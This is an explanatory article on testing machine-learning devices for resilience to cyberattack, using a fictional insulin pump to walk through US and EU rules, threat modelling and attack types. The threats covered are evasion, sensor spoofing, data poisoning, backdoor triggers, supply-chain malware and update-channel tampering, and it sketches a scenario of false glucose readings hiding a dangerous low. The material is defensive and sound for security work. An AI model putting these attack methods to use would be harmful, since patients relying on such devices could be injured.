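# Testing devices that use machine learning for resilience to cyberattack

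## Devices that use machine learning and what resilience means

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour is learned from data, unlike ordinary software, which follows rules written by a programmer. Many products now depend on such models. A heart monitor may use one to detect an irregular beat, a car to recognise a stop sign, and an insulin pump to predict a patient's blood sugar. Anyone who can tamper with the model, or with what goes into it, may be able to make the product behave dangerously. Testing for resilience to cyberattack means finding out, before release, whether the product can resist such tampering, stay safe during an attack and recover afterwards.

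An ML-enabled device is any physical or software product whose function depends on a model learned from data. Medicine has the most explicit rules for these products. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), distinguishes the device from the model. The model turns new input data into a prediction, while the device contains one or more models and everything else it needs to do its medical job. Testing only the model therefore leaves out the sensor, the radio, the motor and the patient.

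By December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025). About three quarters of them process radiology images. Far fewer manage blood glucose, but these have relatively more reports of adverse events, and patients mostly use them at home with no clinician watching.

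### One reading's path through an insulin pump

The worked example is a fictional insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies have stopped making insulin and who must supply it themselves. Too much insulin can kill in hours and too little in days (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, *GlucOS*, 2024). The more urgent danger is hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause dizziness, coma or death. *Deep Learning-Based Hypoglycemia Classification Across Multiple Prediction Horizons* (2025) sets the threshold at 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The pump uses the same threshold and is meant to stop delivering insulin before glucose falls that low.

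Every five minutes a sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends the number to the pump by radio. Software on the pump checks the message, places the value on a regular five-minute grid, deals with any gaps and rescales the number to suit the model. Engineers call this step preprocessing. The last 12 values then go into the model, which returns an estimated probability that glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL within the next 30 minutes. A decision rule, a line or two of ordinary code, compares that probability with a fixed threshold. In symbols, with *g* for a glucose reading and *t* counting five-minute steps:

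*x*ₜ = (*g*ₜ₋₁₁, …, *g*ₜ)

*p*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ)

suspend insulin if *p*ₜ ≥ τ

The model is *f*, and the manufacturer sets the threshold τ. The pump suspends insulin if the probability reaches τ and otherwise keeps delivering it. Five minutes later, the cycle repeats on a window that shares 11 of its 12 values with the previous one.

Real pumps already do something similar. Basal-IQ, covered in an Italian position statement, *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, also predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and suspends insulin if the prediction is 80 mg/dL or less. A second, cruder rule suspends insulin if the sensor already reads 70 mg/dL or less. The fictional pump starts out without this second rule, but it restarts the way existing pumps do. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* explains that if the user does nothing, insulin resumes at its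 programmed rate after two hours at most.

Researchers differ on whether any pump on sale counts as ML-enabled. Mitra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none of the automated insulin systems on the market did, though they expected the control algorithms to move toward machine learning. Venugopalan and colleagues count the statistical methods in some of those systems as an older form of machine learning, and say only that none used deep neural networks (large models with many layers of learned parameters). The fictional pump is a small step beyond the products in both papers.

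Many devices put a person between the model and the action. In the glucose system of *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), a detector screens each reading for signs of tampering, the model forecasts glucose, a phone app calculates a dose from the forecast, and the patient approves the dose before the pump delivers it. A person may catch an error that the software missed. But IMDRF warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement, and even an alert clinician can struggle to spot errors because healthy and unhealthy readings vary so much between patients.

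Two other parts of the system, a phone app and the manufacturer's cloud server, sit beside this path. The fictional pump sends readings to the app, which passes them to the server. The manufacturer's staff monitor the model's performance and train new versions, and the new model files and settings return through the app to the pump. An attacker could start from either connection. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), by testers at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that an intruder who can replace the saved model file or edit the threshold in a settings file does not need clever mathematics.

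An attacker also doesn't need to break into the pump. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) studied a setup in which a glucose meter, an app, a cloud model and a pump came from different makers. They assumed that the pump and the cloud server were secure, but false readings from the meter or its Bluetooth link could still mislead the model.

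### Training, and failure without a bug

Developers train a model on examples whose answers they already know. For the pump, an example is a run of 12 readings from an old recording, and the answer is whether that patient's glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in the next half hour. The model starts with more or less arbitrary parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A training algorithm compares its predictions with the true answers, nudges the parameters to shrink the error, and repeats this many times over. Formally, it looks for parameters θ that make the average error

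(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

small over *N* examples, where *y*ᵢ is the true answer and *L* measures how wrong a prediction is. Developers then check the result on recordings that they kept out of training, fix the parameters and install the model. Running the finished model on new readings is called inference, and it is all that the fictional pump itself ever does.

*PMB-NN* (2026), a recent study of glucose forecasting, illustrates the kind of data such models learn from. It used 26,707 hours of recordings from 25 people with type 1 diabetes, each recorded for six to eight weeks. The model uses three hours of history at five-minute steps to forecast glucose 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. The youngest person was 27 and the median age was 65.

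Suppose a manufacturer trained the pump's model on those recordings and then sold the pump for children. The code would run as its programmers intended and every calculation would be correct, but the predictions might still be wrong, because nothing in training tied the parameters to a child's metabolism. Nobody could fix this like a conventional bug, by finding the line where the code differs from what the programmer meant, because there is no such line.

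A model's performance can also decline slowly. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes models that degrade as dirt builds up on a sensor, or because an update to the sensor's software subtly changed the data. It adds that models cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside the range of their training data. They return an answer anyway, often with no indication that it may be unreliable.

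Preprocessing can also cause problems. *PMB-NN* filled the background insulin input with zeros where its recordings lacked that data, a reasonable choice that the paper documents. But a zero can also mean that the pump delivered nothing, and an engineer who later confused the two meanings could get bad forecasts from software that passes all its checks.

IMDRF warns that a manufacturer may mistake deliberate damage to a model for natural drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data comes to differ from the training data. A good accuracy score offers little protection. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) notes that such scores describe performance on the developers' test data, not how the model behaves under attack or a year later.

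### Safety, security, robustness and resilience

People often use these four words interchangeably, but testers need to distinguish them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines all four. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a NIST framework now under revision, defines a system as safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A system is secure if its protections prevent unauthorised access and use, and so preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data.

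In the same chapter, robustness means maintaining a level of performance across a variety of circumstances. Model testers need a narrower, measurable definition of robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays correct when its input changes.

Resilience has no single official definition. NIST's glossary lists about a dozen, and the one that best fits a device under attack describes a system that keeps operating, even in a degraded state, and quickly recovers its essential functions after an attack succeeds. NIST's definition of the related term *cyber resiliency* adds anticipating attacks and adapting to them. Dark Reading's *NIST Cyber Resiliency Framework Extended to Include Critical Infrastructure Controls* states the assumption behind these definitions, which is that the attacker is already inside or will be at some point. For a device, resilience is the ability to resist an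 attack, stay safe while it lasts, and recover afterwards.

A device can have one of these properties and lack another. If every link to the fictional pump is encrypted and every update is signed, but the model was trained on the wrong patients, the pump is secure but unsafe. If the model is robust to small changes in the pump's readings but the update channel is left open, someone can still replace the model. A pump that shuts down at the first odd message and then has to go back to the factory may have avoided an overdose, but it is not resilient.

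The most instructive case is a resilient device that contains a weak model. GlucOS, built by Venugopalan and colleagues, is designed for the possibility that its machine-learning model is malicious. Every five minutes, the model and a simple controller each propose a rate of insulin delivery. The controller responds only to what the sensor and pump have recorded so far. The software adds up how far the model's proposals have departed from the controller's over the past three hours. While the total stays within a limit, the software uses the model's rate. Beyond the limit, it reduces the dose. The model can therefore exceed the controller by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, which the body's own production of glucose should help to use up. The researchers tested the design in simulation, including under attack, and in real use by seven people.

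That is good evidence for the design, within its assumptions. One assumption is that the glucose sensor's readings are accurate. If an attacker falsifies them, the simple controller receives the same false readings as the model, and comparing the two reveals much less. A claim that a device is resilient therefore means little without a list of the attacks it covers.

Insulin also complicates the idea of a safe state, a reduced mode of operation in which the device cannot cause the harm in question. If the harm is low blood glucose, the obvious safe state for a pump is to suspend delivery. This is safe only for a while, because a patient who gets no insulin will eventually face a different danger. The pump therefore has to recover and resume delivery to keep the patient safe.

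### What ordinary security testing covers

Security testing was well established long before machine learning arrived, and a device that uses machine learning needs all of it. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance of February 2026 gives a reasonable list of the tests. Testers check that each security requirement works. They carry out fuzz testing, feeding the device large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to see what breaks. They scan for known vulnerabilities, list the third-party components in the software, search the code for built-in passwords, and look for small weaknesses that add up to a large one. They also carry out penetration testing, in which skilled people are authorised to try to break in.

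These methods are good at finding places where software accepts something it should refuse. For example, a decent test will show whether the pump's software rejects a glucose reading of minus 5. But the pump could also receive 12 readings near 120 mg/dL while the patient's real glucose is dropping. Each reading has the right format and lies in the normal range. If the interference happened at the sensor itself, the messages may even carry valid digital signatures. The software doesn't crash or break any rule in its code. A scanner would find nothing wrong, because the failure lies in the relation between the readings, the model and the patient.

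Testing each component on its own also misses risks that arise from how the components work together. Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can read the commands sent to a pump but cannot change them. This leak is minor in isolation but serious in the whole system, because the attacker can use the information to craft more effective false glucose readings.

NIST has acknowledged the gap for years. Its *AI RMF 1.0* lists difficulty in "determining what to test" among the ways AI differs from traditional software. NIST's *AI Research* page, updated in August 2026, still describes existing guidance as unable to deal fully with evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a finished model gives a wrong output. Mitra and colleagues reviewed the public summaries that companies had filed with the FDA and found that, for over 65% of the ML-enabled devices, the summary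 either gave no information on how the company assessed security risk or described a method the researchers judged inadequate. These summaries are brief, so missing information doesn't prove that nobody tested the device.

The older methods remain just as urgent, because an attacker with a choice will take the easier way in. The National Academies call strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, probably most, attacks on AI components, and say that traditional threats often outweigh the new ones.

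### The attack to fear, and the order of the work

The main danger for the fictional pump is an attack that hides a coming low. The patient's glucose is falling, and the true readings *x* would push the model's output over the threshold τ. The attacker feeds the model altered readings *x*′ instead, with *f*(*x*′) < τ, so the pump keeps delivering insulin. Delivered insulin can't be removed, and Venugopalan and colleagues note that a dose can take up to six hours to absorb fully. The Italian position statement warns that suspension works too slowly to treat a low that has already begun, so the pump must act before then.

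A single wrong prediction delays the warning by five minutes, because the pump makes a new prediction at the next reading. To use up the full 30-minute warning, an attacker has to cause about six wrong predictions in a row, using overlapping readings that must be consistent with one another. A test that counts wrong predictions on isolated windows could therefore overstate the danger, or miss an attack that does harm slowly. The opposite error, a false alarm that stops insulin unnecessarily, is less urgent but can leave the patient with high glucose.

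Evaluators start with the rules, which determine what evidence a manufacturer must produce before selling the pump. Next they choose the threats: who might attack, what those people could reach, and what harm could follow. They then write the safety criterion, the pass condition that links a test result to acceptable harm, and fix it before testing so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. After that, they attack the model's inputs, its training data and files, and finally the complete device. Last, they decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for the pump to go on sale.

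## What must be shown before the device may be sold

The fictional pump must pass an outside review, as well as its manufacturer's own tests, before it can be sold. In the United States, FDA staff read the application and decide whether the pump may be sold. In the European Union, most of the checking is done by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. Cars follow another system, in which a government authority approves each type of vehicle.

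The manufacturer of a medical device, or a testing company it hires, carries out the test attacks, and reviewers mostly read the evidence. The rules on what evidence to submit therefore largely determine which tests take place. Some of these rules are laws, which are binding. Others are guidance, which sets out how a regulator thinks a manufacturer can meet the law, though the manufacturer may choose another way. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law makes them compulsory, but following one is often the easiest way to convince a reviewer.

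### The American law on cyber devices

The main binding rule in the United States is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022 and which has applied to new applications since 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices". The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device meets this definition if it contains software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

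Under the FDA's reading, a device meets the second condition if it could connect to the internet by any route, whether or not the manufacturer intended this. The FDA's examples include Bluetooth and a USB port used only for servicing. The fictional pump has no internet connection of its own, but it meets the condition because it has a radio link to the phone app.

Section 524B imposes three duties. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and must supply patches, urgently if a vulnerability is critical. It must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The FDA counts update servers and other elements under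 the manufacturer's control as related systems, so the second duty also covers the pump's app and cloud server.

None of these duties is specific to machine learning. A bill of materials would list the software library that runs the pump's model, but it does not have to list the model's training recordings, which affect its predictions at least as much.

A second binding rule, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026. It makes an international standard, ISO 13485, part of American law and requires manufacturers to manage risks, verify that the design meets its requirements and validate that the product suits its intended use. The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance the next day. The guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it marks a recommendation.

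### Reasonable assurance and substantial equivalence

For the highest-risk devices, the manufacturer normally applies for premarket approval. It must show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA judges the device on the evidence for that device alone.

Many other devices take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. They may differ technically, but the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

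The predicate need not use machine learning. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA accepts that a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without it if it meets the usual conditions. The predicate for the fictional pump might therefore be an older pump that forecasts glucose with a simple formula. False glucose readings would mislead that formula too, so the model's exposure to them hardly raises a different question of safety. Tampering with training data is harder to compare if engineers wrote the older formula by hand.

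Comparing a device with its predicate is also not enough if the predicate is insecure. The FDA says it therefore considers new threats and changes in the places where people use the device. In its example, alarm software for a hospital nursing station lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently discovered threat. The agency could ask for more data and would probably find the software not substantially equivalent if the answer was inadequate.

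Section 524B applies to cyber devices on both routes, so a pump that compares well with its predicate must still meet the law's cybersecurity requirements. The FDA also interprets the 2022 legislation as allowing it to consider whether there is reasonable assurance of cybersecurity when it judges a device's safety and effectiveness.

### The tests that the FDA recommends

The February 2026 guidance groups security tests under four headings, the first of which is security requirements. The manufacturer provides evidence that it implemented each requirement, and explains where it drew the system's boundaries and why. For example, if the fictional pump is required to accept readings only from its paired sensor, a test would show that it rejects readings from another sensor.

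Next, in threat mitigation testing, the manufacturer shows that its protections work against the threats in its threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they know and can reach, and what harm could follow. The FDA wants this evidence to cover the whole system, the update path, particular uses such as delivering treatment, and attacks that could harm many patients at once. Such widespread attacks are a serious concern for the pump because its manufacturer sends every patient the same model file, so one tampered file could affect them all.

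Vulnerability testing covers the fuzz testing, scanning and code analysis described earlier. For penetration testing, the fourth heading, the manufacturer submits a report on who did the tests, how they did them, and what they found.

The FDA also asks how independent the testers were from the designers, and wants to see any outside tester's original report. The manufacturer should justify each decision not to fix a problem. A small bug that a company could reasonably leave alone in ordinary software testing, because it rarely matters, may need fixing in security testing if an attacker could easily exploit it.

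The amount of evidence should grow with the cybersecurity risk. The guidance contrasts a simple thermometer that connects to nothing, which needs few protections, with one that is part of a safety-critical control loop, which needs substantially more work. A glucose sensor that feeds an insulin pump is closer to the second thermometer.

In an appendix, the FDA uses the readings a glucose monitor sends to an automated insulin pump as an example of data that could harm a patient if faked. It recommends verifying where such data came from. It also acknowledges that cryptography can show that a message wasn't altered, but not that the value inside is valid, so it suggests checking that values fall within safe limits. Range checks would still accept plausible false readings that hide low blood sugar.

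None of the four headings specifically mentions an attack designed to mislead a model. A manufacturer could cover such an attack under threat mitigation, but only if its threat model included it.

The guidance fits machine learning least well where it deals with changes to a device. For changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, the FDA recommends a shorter set of documents, and one of its examples is a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. This makes sense for most software, but retraining the pump's model could fit the same description, and the retrained model might be easier to mislead than the old one. The shorter set isn't an exemption, because the FDA says only that such changes are generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it will still consider known concerns. A careful manufacturer would still repeat its test attacks on the new model.

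### The draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's draft of 7 January 2025 directly addresses attacks on models. The draft covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device, from collecting data to monitoring performance after sale. Its short section on cybersecurity lists several threats, including evasion and poisoning. Poisoning means altering training data or model parameters to make the model faulty.

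Manufacturers should include anything specific to AI in their threat models and risk assessments. They should describe how they protect sensitive data, for example through access controls and encryption. They should also explain why their security tests suit the model's risks. Those tests should include at least fuzz testing and penetration testing.

This minimum is surprisingly conventional, since neither method necessarily includes a search for glucose readings that would make the pump give the wrong dose. A penetration tester might take over the phone app without looking for such readings.

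Still, a manufacturer that did only these two tests would have trouble meeting the rest of the recommendation. The FDA wants manufacturers to explain how their testing addresses the model's risks, and it lists evasion among those risks. A reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence about evasion, though the draft doesn't specify what that evidence should be.

One suggested defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on manipulated examples so that it learns to resist them. This can make the model less accurate on normal data, and the FDA wants manufacturers to explain how they handled the trade-off. For the pump, a model that resists manipulation better might also miss more genuine lows. A reviewer would need results for both manipulated and ordinary readings to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

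The FDA had still not issued a final version of the draft by early December 2026. According to MedTech Dive, in fiscal 2026 the draft was on the agency's B-list, for documents it would finish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The final recommendations will not be binding. The text will also need updating, because it relies on a 2023 edition of the cybersecurity guidance that the FDA has since replaced. In August the FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which is not guidance.

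### A specialised report on machine learning

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards organisation, published *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515) in 2025. It covers threats specific to medical software that uses machine learning, from data collection and design through to use and maintenance. It leaves out the security risks that all medical devices share, so a manufacturer can't rely on it alone.

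The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards, effective 19 February 2026, as Arnett reported in the trade magazine *24×7*. A manufacturer may now declare in its application that it followed CR515, but it has no legal duty to do so.

CR515 is on that list, but it is a consensus report, which AAMI can produce faster and with less review than a full standard. Eric Henry, a quality compliance adviser, told Arnett that the report's considerations were valuable but it was unclear how to fit them into existing development procedures. He would base security work on IEC 81001-5-1, an established standard for health software, and add the relevant parts of CR515.

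Henry also warned against taking "voluntary" too literally. He said he had seen the FDA copy text from recognised standards into letters telling manufacturers what was missing from their applications. That is one consultant's experience, but a pump manufacturer that ignored CR515 would at least want to be able to explain why.

### Medical devices in Europe

Europe's basic law for medical devices, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, with risk management that includes information security. They must also set minimum security measures for the equipment and networks that the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. These duties already apply to the fictional pump's manufacturer, which would need a certificate from a notified body. The regulation has no separate rules for attacks on learned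 models.

The EU's AI Act addresses attacks on machine-learning models much more directly than section 524B does. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack on models, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. What counts as "appropriate" is largely left to judgement.

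Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The EU delayed the requirements in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. High-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment and education must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed and don't depend on when supporting standards are ready. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A pump released in July 2028, just before the deadline, could therefore avoid Article 15 for years.

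Under the amended law, an AI model inside a medical device is high-risk if it is a safety component and the device is of a kind that requires outside assessment. A model is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The pump requires outside assessment, and its model is a safety component because its job is to stop insulin before blood sugar falls dangerously low. A model that only made the app more convenient to use would not be a safety component.

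Harmonised European standards are supposed to make Article 15 more concrete. A manufacturer who follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A manufacturer designing a pump for 2028 still has no harmonised standard that explains how to test its model against attack.

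The European Union allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements that overlap with medical device law where that law already gives equivalent protection, as long as the level of protection does not fall.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most other products with digital components, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must build in security appropriate to the risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and deal with vulnerabilities found later. A home security camera that uses a model to recognise intruders would normally come under this law. The Act excludes medical devices covered by the Medical Device Regulation and vehicles covered by EU vehicle safety law.

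If a high-risk AI product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, EU law treats it as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's formal declaration covers them. Because of the exclusion, the pump's manufacturer cannot use this rule and will have to show compliance with Article 15 in some other way.

### Vehicles

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The European Union says that industry-specific laws will adopt corresponding requirements for cars and certain other products "in due course". For now, the main binding cybersecurity rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, in the countries that apply it. In the EU it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

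Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer first obtains a certificate showing that it has a system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, and then applies for approval of each vehicle type. It must assess the risks, put protections in place and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests to check that they work. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, also tests a sample vehicle to check that the manufacturer installed the protections it described. This check doesn't have to include an attack on a machine-learning model.

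Two voluntary documents give more detail. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to manage cybersecurity from a vehicle's concept to the end of its life, including how to analyse threats. Manufacturers often use it to support their case under Regulation 155, but it is not specific to machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It deals mainly with models that fail because of errors or inadequate training.

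A car manufacturer has to make someone responsible for testing whether a sticker on a stop sign can cause the car's camera model to classify it as a speed limit sign. Otherwise, security engineers working from ISO/SAE 21434 might leave this attack to the safety team because it never touches the car's computers, and the safety team, working from ISO/PAS 8800, might leave it to security because it involves an attacker.

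### No numerical limit for attacks

Two broader documents also cover the security of AI. The European standards organisation ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025 as specification TS 104 223, which later became the European standard EN 304 223. The requirements set out 13 principles, from secure design to safe disposal, and include testing before release. They are voluntary and apply to AI in general. The IMDRF document from 2026 is specific to medical devices but is still a draft, and the final version will have legal force only where a national regulator grants it.

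None of the laws or FDA documents sets a numerical limit for attacks on a model. They do not specify a maximum attack success rate (the share of test cases in which an attack within set limits causes the defined failure), how far a tester should alter a glucose reading, or how many attempts the tester should make. The voluntary documents also mainly cover processes and good practice.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to state their system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. But they supply the figure themselves, and accuracy does not measure resistance to attack. The article also tells the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, which suggests that lawmakers knew there was no settled method to put into the law.

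There are good reasons to avoid a universal limit. A change of 10 mg/dL in a glucose reading is not obviously comparable to a few altered pixels in an X-ray, and the same change in glucose matters more when the patient is close to a low. A fixed number would also encourage manufacturers to tune their models to pass one test, and could soon be out of date as attacks improved.

Results from different companies may not be comparable if their tests assume attackers of different strength. For example, one pump manufacturer might let its testers change each glucose reading by up to 5 mg/dL and report that 1% of attacks succeed, while a competitor allows changes of up to 30 mg/dL and reports 20%. The first pump faced a much weaker attacker and might have done worse under the same conditions, so a reviewer can't tell from the two percentages which pump is safer. Each manufacturer therefore has to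 explain why its limits match what a real attacker could do to its pump.

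## Choosing the threats to test

A test team cannot try every possible attack on the pump, so it chooses which ones to test and records them in the threat model. The threat model matters as much as the quality of the tests. If the team never considered the phone app as a way in, it will not attack the app, and a clean result will be very weak evidence that the pump can withstand an attack.

*Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, points manufacturers to a method built on four questions: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job? An evaluator has to answer the first two before choosing any tests.

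### Drawing the system

The evaluator begins by drawing a diagram, which for the fictional pump has boxes for the patient's body, the sensor, the pump, the phone app, the manufacturer's server, and the suppliers of software and training data. Arrows show what passes between them, such as glucose readings going out and new model files coming back. Chase and colleagues would also include the rented parts of the server, because a cloud company runs them and the manufacturer has less control over them.

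Next, the evaluator marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where a component receives data from a source it does not control, so the data should not be trusted automatically. The radio link from the sensor to the pump crosses one, as does the link from the app, which runs on a phone that the patient also uses for games and email. Other boundaries lie around the server and between the manufacturer and the suppliers of its recordings and software libraries. The boundary between the skin and the sensor is easy to miss because nobody sends a message across it, but someone who interferes with the sensor there changes the readings before any encryption applies.

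Medical systems can be harder to diagram than cars. According to Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, a carmaker typically designs both the vehicle and its cloud software, whereas patients or clinics often assemble a medical system after the sale from different companies' parts. If the pump works with three brands of sensor, its threat model has to cover all three.

### Describing the attacker

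The evaluator has to decide what the attacker wants, knows and can access, because the word "attacker" is too vague to test against.

Attackers may have goals other than the most alarming one, causing dangerously low blood sugar. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* suggests asking what it would take for a model to return a result that shuts out legitimate users. For the pump, the equivalent is an attack that makes it withhold insulin from a patient who needs it.

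*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) uses the field's standard terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, and a grey-box attacker knows part of it. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can submit inputs and see the outputs. Anyone who buys a pump can try to extract the model file that all the patients share, so a manufacturer would be wrong to assume a black-box attacker just because it has never published its model.

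Access depends on who the attacker is. A stranger on a train can reach the radio link. A relative who knows the phone's PIN can reach the app, and a contractor with a server password might reach the training data.

### Tracing an attack to a physical harm

Security teams can easily list many software flaws without knowing which could hurt anyone. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), as Hallajiyan and colleagues describe it, analysts start instead by identifying unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. They then list the system's control actions, work out when each one would be unsafe, and set constraints to prevent those situations.

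For the pump, the loss is death or serious injury from low glucose. The hazard is that insulin keeps flowing while glucose is on course to fall below 70 mg/dL. The pump's two control actions are delivering insulin, which is unsafe when glucose is about to fall too low, and suspending delivery, which is unsafe when the patient has already gone too long without insulin. One constraint might be that the pump must not keep delivering insulin based on untrustworthy readings.

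The evaluator can now write a threat that someone could test:

*A person within radio range, who has studied the model on their own pump, sends false readings to the pump of a sleeping patient. The predicted probability stays below the threshold, so the pump keeps delivering insulin. The patient's glucose falls below 70 mg/dL and the patient does not wake.*

The threat model should also include anything that might interrupt this chain. For instance, a low-glucose alarm on the phone could wake the patient, but it won't sound if it relies on the same false readings.

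### The main kinds of attack

Evasion alters the input to a finished model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a 2013 demonstration in which faint noise added to a photograph of a school bus made a model label it an ostrich. With the pump, an attacker might change several glucose readings by a few mg/dL so that the model no longer predicts low glucose and the pump fails to suspend insulin in time.

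Sensor spoofing makes a sensor, or the link from it, report a false measurement. If the false readings look steady, the model may work correctly and still leave the patient in danger. Attackers would often use spoofing to carry out evasion, but the two are worth separating because they call for different defences. Training a model to tolerate small changes does not protect against a wholly invented series of readings.

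Poisoning alters the training data or the model's parameters. An attacker could relabel old recordings so that nights ending in a low count as safe, and the trained model would miss similar lows in future. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Smith and Ingram give the example of a model that recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but reported a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. The National Academies consider it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

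The danger from poisoned data also depends on when a model learns. The pump's model is locked, so its parameters stay fixed until the manufacturer trains and checks a new version. An adaptive model keeps learning from patient data while in use. Chase and colleagues warn that this can expose the model to more malicious data and may bypass the check against a fixed test set that could have revealed an attack.

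A manufacturer can also introduce a fault by using someone else's software. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public software index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Developers' computers could then install the malicious package, which stole data from them. In early 2024, people found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models, and were still finding others a year later. Opening one of these models could run an attacker's code, so a pump manufacturer that used one might lose control of the computers that build its software.

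An attacker who compromises the update channel can change the software, model or settings on pumps already in use. Raising the threshold τ far enough would turn off the pump's protection, so the attacker would not have to fool the model.

Model theft and data leakage don't change the pump, so neither injures a patient directly. But someone with a stolen model can test false readings on it in private until some work. Leaked records expose medical histories. A related attack, membership inference, reveals whether a particular person's data was in the training set, which here would suggest that the person has diabetes.

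Denial of service makes a function unavailable. Jamming the radio would leave gaps in the model's 12 readings. If the pump then fell back on its programmed rate, it would deliver insulin with no warning of low glucose. If it stopped delivering insulin, the patient's glucose would eventually rise too high. Smith and Ingram describe another version, in which attackers flood a system with false positives until its output is useless. A patient whose pump raises false alarms four nights in a row may well turn the feature off.

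Prompt injection requires a language model, which the pump does not have. Prompt injection would become a threat if the app gained an assistant that could read a patient's messages and change the pump's settings. Chase and colleagues report that language models are not yet widely used in medical devices.

Smith and Ingram argue that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get into the system. The threat model should therefore include easy ways of hiding a low as well as sophisticated ones.

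### Three published lists

Evaluators can start from the seven risks listed in the FDA's 2025 draft: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Model inversion means working out details of the training data from the model's responses. Data leakage here means that outsiders get hold of sensitive data, though machine-learning engineers also use the phrase for test data that has been included in training by mistake.

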